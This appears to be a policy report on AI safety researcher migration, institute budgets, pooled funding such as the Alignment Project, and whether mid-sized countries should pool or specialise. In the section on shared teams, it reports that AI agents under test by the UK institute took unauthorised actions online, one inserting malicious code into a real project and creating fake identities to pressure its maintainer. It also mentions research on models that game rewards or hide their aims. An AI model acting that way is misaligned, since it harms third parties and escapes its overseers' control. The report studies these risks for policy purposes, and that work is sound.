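In the model, the number of departures is a poor measure of brain drain because, once the number of researchers in the country is stable, as many people leave each year as are trained or arrive. In the first case, 24 trainees leave as soon as they finish and 20 established researchers leave each year, for a total of 44. If 60 percent of trainees stay, 16 leave at once and 28 leave later, which is also 44. A country with 133 researchers can therefore have the same number of departures as one with 280. How long people work in the country before they leave is a more useful measure.

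Recruiting one more experienced person each year eventually adds 6.7 researchers to the stock in the original case, while training one more adds 2.7, because most trainees leave. An experienced recruit can also supervise new trainees, but the model leaves this out and counts a professor with ten students the same as someone who has just finished a doctorate. Losing the professor could reduce the number of trainees for years, so the long-term case for keeping senior people is stronger than the table shows.

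### Are researchers leaving the United States?

Fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States, which gives mid-sized countries a chance to attract more of them. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). About half of the decline since 2017 therefore happened in the last year.

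Fortune's (2026) account of the same report notes that more researchers still enter the United States than leave it. Departures seem to be rising, however. Among American workers in interface's data who changed jobs, the share who took a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent in 2025. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting that draws parallels with AI, points to anti-immigration sentiment, political instability and better opportunities elsewhere as reasons for leaving.

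International moves have also become less common overall. About 315,000 AI workers changed countries in 2025, 12 percent fewer than the year before, according to data from the consultancy BCG. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, still ranks the United States first for internationally mobile AI workers. This is hard to reconcile with an 80 percent fall in one year, unless the AI Index is measuring a much narrower group, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

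Canada has benefited less than one might expect. BCG (2026) reports that it fell from the top three destinations for highly skilled workers to seventh in 2025. The Center for Global Development mentions tighter migration rules in Canada and the UK. Germany rose to third among destinations for research talent, and more AI workers moved to Sweden, according to Outsourcing Today's *Global mobility of highly skilled talent falls nearly 12%*.

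None of these figures covers safety researchers separately. American labs and funders can still draw them to the United States, and the strongest models are still American. Canada gained three recruits from universities in New York and Florida, but they probably didn't give up access to unreleased models by leaving.

### A loss to the country or a gain for everyone?

Weather forecasting illustrates both views of emigration. *The First Compute Arms Race* describes how students of the Japanese meteorologist Shigekata Syono emigrated to the United States after the Second World War, while Carl-Gustaf Rossby moved from there to Sweden. One of Syono's students, Syukuro Manabe, built some of the first computer climate models at a US government laboratory and won a Nobel Prize in 2021. Japan lost Manabe, but it benefits from climate science as much as other countries do. Rossby was a Swede who had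 made his career in America, and his group in Stockholm helped Sweden start regular computer forecasts in 1954, before the United States.

On one view, emigration is mainly a loss. The Dutch ROBUST programme costs about €500,000 per planned doctoral researcher, including lab running costs. The Netherlands gets several years of research for this, but if the graduate then moves to London, it loses a potential supervisor and government adviser. Even a few departures could be serious for a team as small as Korea's evaluators.

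The other view is that emigrants contribute more to safety abroad than they would at home. A Finnish researcher who helps Anthropic make its models harder to misuse protects people in Finland too. In Helsinki, the same person might have spent years studying weaker models with too little computing power. If the aim is to reduce the risks from AI for everyone, Finland's spending on that researcher's training was useful.

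The size of this global gain depends on whom the lab would otherwise have hired. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and some of them are probably almost as good as those it accepts. One more beginner from Finland may therefore add little by taking a place that another capable person would have filled. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are much scarcer. When one moves to a hub, the hub gains more, but the country they leave also loses more, including the students they would have trained.

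The gain also depends on what emigrants do after they move. Clay quickly estimated that about 4.5 percent of the fellowship alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Even safety research can speed up AI development. Kidd gives the example of training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and which made chatbots useful enough to sell. People who think faster development is the main danger will see less benefit in sending researchers to frontier labs.

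The two views also differ over whose interests count. Denmark has less than 0.1 percent of the world's population, so it receives a tiny part of a benefit that everyone shares equally. The Danish finance ministry could reasonably regard a researcher's move to San Francisco as a loss even if the world gains. A government that funds safety research partly as a contribution to other countries, as it might fund vaccines, should count the global benefit as well.

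A country can recover part of the loss if its emigrants stay in touch. They can supervise students from a distance, recommend them for jobs, or explain to officials at home how a lab tests its models. Governments could make this easier by paying for visiting posts of a month or two each year. But a lab's employees have to keep its secrets. An emigrant at OpenAI can teach Danish testers a great deal about good methods, but probably can't tell them what the next model will be able to do. Employees also have a conflict of interest, which a ministry should consider when it asks them for advice on their lab's products.

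## Is it better to build a national institute, pool resources or specialise?

Germany is rich enough to build a full national institute. For the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, a shared testing team makes more sense, provided each government keeps a few people who can interpret the results. Canada and Korea have institutes, but each is too small to cover every serious risk, so they have to share the work or choose a speciality.

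### Annual budgets on one scale

The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, which matches the 121.6 billion won that Lee Jeong-heon's office gave when comparing it with Korea. The table converts each sum at rounded rates of €1.15 to the pound, €0.62 to the Canadian dollar, €0.67 to the Singapore dollar and 1,600 won to the euro. Canada and Singapore announced totals, not annual budgets, so their figures in the table are based on an assumed funding period of five years.

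| Institute | Annual sum | In euros | Per resident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million | 76 million | €1.10 | Budgeted |
| Korea | 8.9 billion won | 5.6 million | €0.11 | Budgeted for 2026 |
| Canada, 2024 money only | C$10 million | 6.2 million | €0.15 | Promised, period assumed |
| Canada, with the 2026 money | C$20 million | 12.4 million | €0.30 | Promised, period assumed |
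| Singapore | S$10 million | 6.7 million | €1.10 | Promised, period assumed |
| Germany (Fox and Leicht) | €60 million | 60 million | €0.72 | Proposed |
| Germany (Bitkom) | €75 million | 75 million | €0.90 | Proposed |

Singapore's figure is for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the national AI safety institute in 2024. It also works on other subjects, such as sharing data without revealing personal details.

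Total spending matters more than spending per resident, because a new model takes as much work to test in Singapore as in London. The budgets of Singapore, Korea and Canada's original plan are each roughly a twelfth of Britain's, although Singapore spends about as much per resident as Britain and ten times as much as Korea.

The British figure leaves out most of the institute's computing advantage, which comes from priority access to national computers. The Canadian figure includes CIFAR's grants to professors. If CIFAR's C$27 million is also spread over five years, the original plan leaves the government side with C$4.6 million (€2.9 million) a year, about half what Korea spends.

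### How the Alignment Project pools money

The Alignment Project is the best example so far of governments paying for AI safety research together. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from partners including Canada's AI safety institute, CIFAR, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's safety institute and others joined later. According to the UK institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Partners could contribute research grants, computing time or venture funding for start-ups.

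The UK institute assessed more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The institute's staff therefore made most of the rejections, when they drew up the shortlist.

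Other countries had some influence through an expert advisory board. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Bengio's organisation LawZero won a grant to track how trustworthy its web data is and to build two AI components, one that proposes explanations and one that checks them. The UK AI Security Institute does not mention the advisory board in its description of how it chose projects, so there may have been no conflict of interest. But a fund that draws on such a small field should publish its rules on conflicts of interest, particularly when OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for research that could expose problems with their own models.

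### What Canada got for C$1 million

Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada's C$1 million paid for four Canadian projects, each with C$165,000 for one year and the possibility of a second. The first year costs C$660,000, and the remaining C$340,000 would extend only two of the four. Since Canadian money went to Canadian researchers, the arrangement was closer to a domestic grant round with British help than to a payment into a common fund.

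Two of the projects are about controlling AI systems. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to look for guarantees about how AI agents will behave when they work together. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying models that develop unwanted behaviours after release, such as earning a reward without doing the task. Kong wants to know whether developers can reliably correct such a model with a small amount of further training or need more fundamental safeguards.

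Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, will train models on simulated data from particle physics. His team writes the simulation, so it knows exactly what process produced the data. This makes it easier to check whether a model has learned the underlying pattern or just a good imitation of it than with ordinary internet text, where nobody knows the process exactly.

Bei Jiang at Alberta is trying to measure failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model fails with probability p on each request, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is

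(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p tests with no failures. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means three million tests. Even at that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. According to Amii (2026), Jiang's project adapts statistical methods that other fields use for rare events, so that testers could estimate such risks without millions of tests.

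CIFAR could have funded all four projects and bought computing time without Britain. The grants are C$65,000 larger than its own Catalyst grants. Britain's advice would have been harder to replace. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute's alignment team can help shape a project and provide an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with. The Canadian proposals also had to compete with applications from around the world, which is a tougher test than a competition among three Canadian institutes that already know each other.

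The project also broadened the Canadian programme. Papernot and Régis had begun with known and emerging risks such as deepfakes and privacy breaches, while Kong's project includes models that hide their real aims. CIFAR might have taken up this subject anyway, but the British competition gave it a reason to do so sooner.

Canada's influence was limited, though, because C$1 million is only about 2 percent of the £27 million. The Canadian grants are also small for the project, at C$165,000 (about £90,000) each, compared with an average of £450,000 if the £27 million is divided among 60 projects, although some of those may run for longer. When the UK institute announced the winners, it promised to open applications for the next round in the summer. It later closed applications and said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A Canadian professor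 who had planned to apply that summer would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

### Two years of the international network

The international network of safety institutes costs its members less than a shared fund, but it has also delivered less. Since November 2024, it has run joint tests in several languages and joint tests of AI agents, and agreed on some principles for automated evaluations. UK AISI reports that the members completed their first guide to good practice around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, where they met companies and civil society groups to compare testing tools.

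The network's new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of measuring AI, which governments can agree on even if they disagree about regulation. The UK took over as coordinator when the name changed in December 2025. Two months earlier, Kim Myung-joo of the Korean institute had told Yoo that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. Kim also said the leading institutes were paying less attention to hypothetical threats from models and more to people who use AI maliciously.

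The US centre hosted that month's meeting in San Diego. NIST, the American standards agency that runs it, says the resulting consensus reflects much of the centre's work, including its draft guide to automated benchmark tests. As with technical standards, members that bring a draft have a good chance of shaping the result, but a country with six evaluators has less time to write one.

This is a modest record for two years, but the institutes learned from the joint tests that the same model got different scores in different test systems, which they could not have learned alone. The network has been much less useful for getting access to models before release, because the companies control that access and members can't share it. Korea, a member from the beginning, had not tested any model before release by August 2026.

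### What governments promised in autumn 2026

Governments made three new agreements on frontier AI between September and November 2026. They differ in how much the members committed to do themselves.

| Agreement | What members commit to | What they only call for or explore |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | No specific action of their own | Mandatory tests before release, shared incident reports, a possible international institution |
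| Canada–UK partnership, 13 October | Regular exchanges on risks and test methods, more information sharing, joint work on standards | Staff exchanges, coordinated evaluations |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | A common evaluation framework, publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, a public repository | A mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents |

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch. They included the leaders of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Iceland, but not those of Korea or Sweden. The US, China and the UK had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

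In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. Governments would have to pass a law to make testing mandatory for every company, and no signatory promises one. The signatories ask UN members only to "explore" creating an international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The Call is useful mainly as a sign that countries without frontier labs want a say in how others test these models.

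Canada and the UK made more practical promises. They will share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada can therefore rely on British testers with more confidence than Korea, Germany or the Nordic countries can, since they are not members. But coordinated evaluations, which would probably help Canada most because it has published so few tests, are still only a possibility. The statement from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also gives no budget or staff numbers, although the partnership dates from May 2024.

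The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) has the most detailed commitments. Nine AI companies signed it along with nine governments, including those of Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and the UK, but not Germany or Korea. A public repository of comparable test results would be especially useful to Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, which could then use other countries' tests without setting up a full institute.

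Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so OpenAI and Anthropic can probably go on choosing their testers. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). It sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

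### When a partner changes course

A country that relies on its partners depends on their politics. The Trump administration renamed and redirected the US institute in 2025, and Wählisch argues that such changes can affect an institute's research, its relations with companies and which risks it studies. A Danish ministry that had relied on the US institute to study how AI discriminates against job applicants, for example, might have had to find another source.

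But the US centre stayed in the network, hosted a meeting and continued to publish tests of Chinese models. The 2025 changes are therefore good evidence that a partner's priorities can shift, but weak evidence that a partner will stop sharing altogether. The export order of June 2026 is better evidence of that risk, because it cut off Korean organisations that already had access to Anthropic's most capable models.

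The British institute also changed its name, during the Munich Security Conference in 2025. Heijmans and colleagues think the timing suggests that Britain wanted to avoid offending the United States. The same month, both countries refused to sign an international agreement at the AI summit in Paris. A mid-sized country that relies on both is therefore less protected than it seems, because they may change their policies together.

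A national institute would protect a country from changes in Washington or London but not from changes in its own government. Wählisch's warning is addressed to Germany, where a new minister could redirect the institute just as easily. To reduce this risk, he recommends stable funding and transparent research priorities. A jointly owned body could be harder to redirect if several governments had to agree and each had promised money for several years. The Alignment Project lacks this advantage because one national institute runs it.

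### What a shared team saves

Pooling saves money because most of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many countries use the results. Suppose 20 models a year are worth testing, and testing each one well costs €300,000 in staff time and computing. These figures are invented, but the total of €6 million is close to Korea's whole budget. Suppose also that each government needs five people, at €150,000 each, to interpret the results and advise ministers. If five countries each test every model, the tests alone cost €30 million a year. One shared testing team and five small national teams would cost €9.75 million.

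The five countries could use some of the savings to fund a second, independent testing team. This would bring their total spending to €15.75 million, still little more than half the cost of five separate programmes. Two teams are enough to show when a result depends on the test system, as happened in the Korea–Singapore exercise. A fifth team repeating the tests would probably add much less than the second.

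Pooling also makes better use of scarce experts. Few people know enough about both microbiology and language models to judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone grow a virus. Five small institutes might each hire one such person, with nobody to check their work. A shared team could employ all five, and would still have four if one left for a frontier lab.

A small institute may also find it hard to test dangerous models safely. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, according to Wählisch. If this can happen to the best-funded tester outside the labs, a team of six should be careful about running similar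 tests. Secure computers and round-the-clock monitoring cost about the same for a small institute as for a large one, which is another reason to share them.

### What each government still has to do itself

Even with a shared team, each government needs people who can judge what a finding means for its own country, as Fox and Leicht argued in the case of Germany. The five people in the example have this role, but they would also need some practice in testing, since it is hard to judge a method without having used it.

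National security is the other strong argument for a national team. Foreign testers can't examine a country's secret networks, and a government may not want its allies to know which of its systems are vulnerable. Pralle and colleagues describe proposals for the German institute to write regular assessments for all the ministries, which requires staff who can handle classified information. This supports having a security-cleared team inside government, but that team doesn't necessarily have to test every model itself.

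A national institute can also make pooling easier, because it gives partners an organisation to work with. By early August, weeks before its official opening, the German institute's core team was in contact with its counterparts in France and the UK and with the EU's AI Office. Joint statements with both countries suggest that Germany will also join the international network. The Netherlands and the Nordic countries have no institute to send to the network's meetings, so they would have little say in what the institutes test, though they could still learn a good deal from published reports.

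The best candidates for pooling may therefore be countries that don't yet have an institute. If the Netherlands and the five Nordic countries each paid the 70 cents per resident that Fox and Leicht's German proposal implies, they would have about €33 million a year, nearly six times the budget of Korea's institute and a little under half that of Britain's. They could keep a third for national teams and still have €22 million for a shared laboratory.

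The six countries would have to agree on where to put the laboratory, who could see classified results, and what it should test first. All six belong to NATO, which should make it easier to share sensitive findings. The joint Nordic AI centre might be a starting point if it had much more money.

### Choosing a speciality

Specialising lets a small institute become good enough at one thing that others want its help. Heijmans and colleagues describe how Singapore picks niches where it can gain and keep an advantage. In AI safety, it has concentrated on testing tools, standards and bringing other countries together. The AI Verify Foundation maintains open-source software and a framework for checking AI systems, and a 2025 conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared research priorities. Singapore has also proposed a standard for testing chatbots and has led the network's multilingual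 tests.

If the five-year assumption is right, Singapore's institute has only a slightly larger budget than Korea's, so its influence probably comes more from consistency than from money. The government chose subjects in which a small team could produce something others would use, and kept working on them.

Heijmans and colleagues advise the Netherlands to build on its own strengths too, instead of copying another country's strategy. They point to The Hague's international courts and the Dutch role in starting a series of summits on military AI in 2023. Specialising in how to verify an international AI agreement would suit these strengths, and few institutes work on this. Dutch lawyers would have to work closely with engineers, because inspectors would need technical ways to check what a data centre is doing.

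Korea already has two good candidates for a speciality, testing standards and Korean-language evaluation. Its language work has given it something to trade, since its agreement with OpenAI involves the institute's Korean data. Canada's natural speciality is alignment research, where it has well-known scientists and has put most of its money. Norway could develop Simula's tests of how models respond to persistent users, which need no special access and cost little.

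A country that specialises depends on others for the research it doesn't do. If Korea concentrated on language and standards, it would still need the UK or the US to warn it about biological and cyber risks, and it could do little if they stopped sharing. It could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to exchange results, for example by trading its test results on Korean-language attacks for British results on hacking. Such a trade works only if Korea's results are useful enough that British testers would not want to lose them.

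Countries that specialise also have to notice when their subject stops being useful. A country that specialised in testing single chatbot replies, for example, would now have to learn to test agents that work for hours. Korea and Singapore have started making this change together, which takes fewer resources from each than making it alone.
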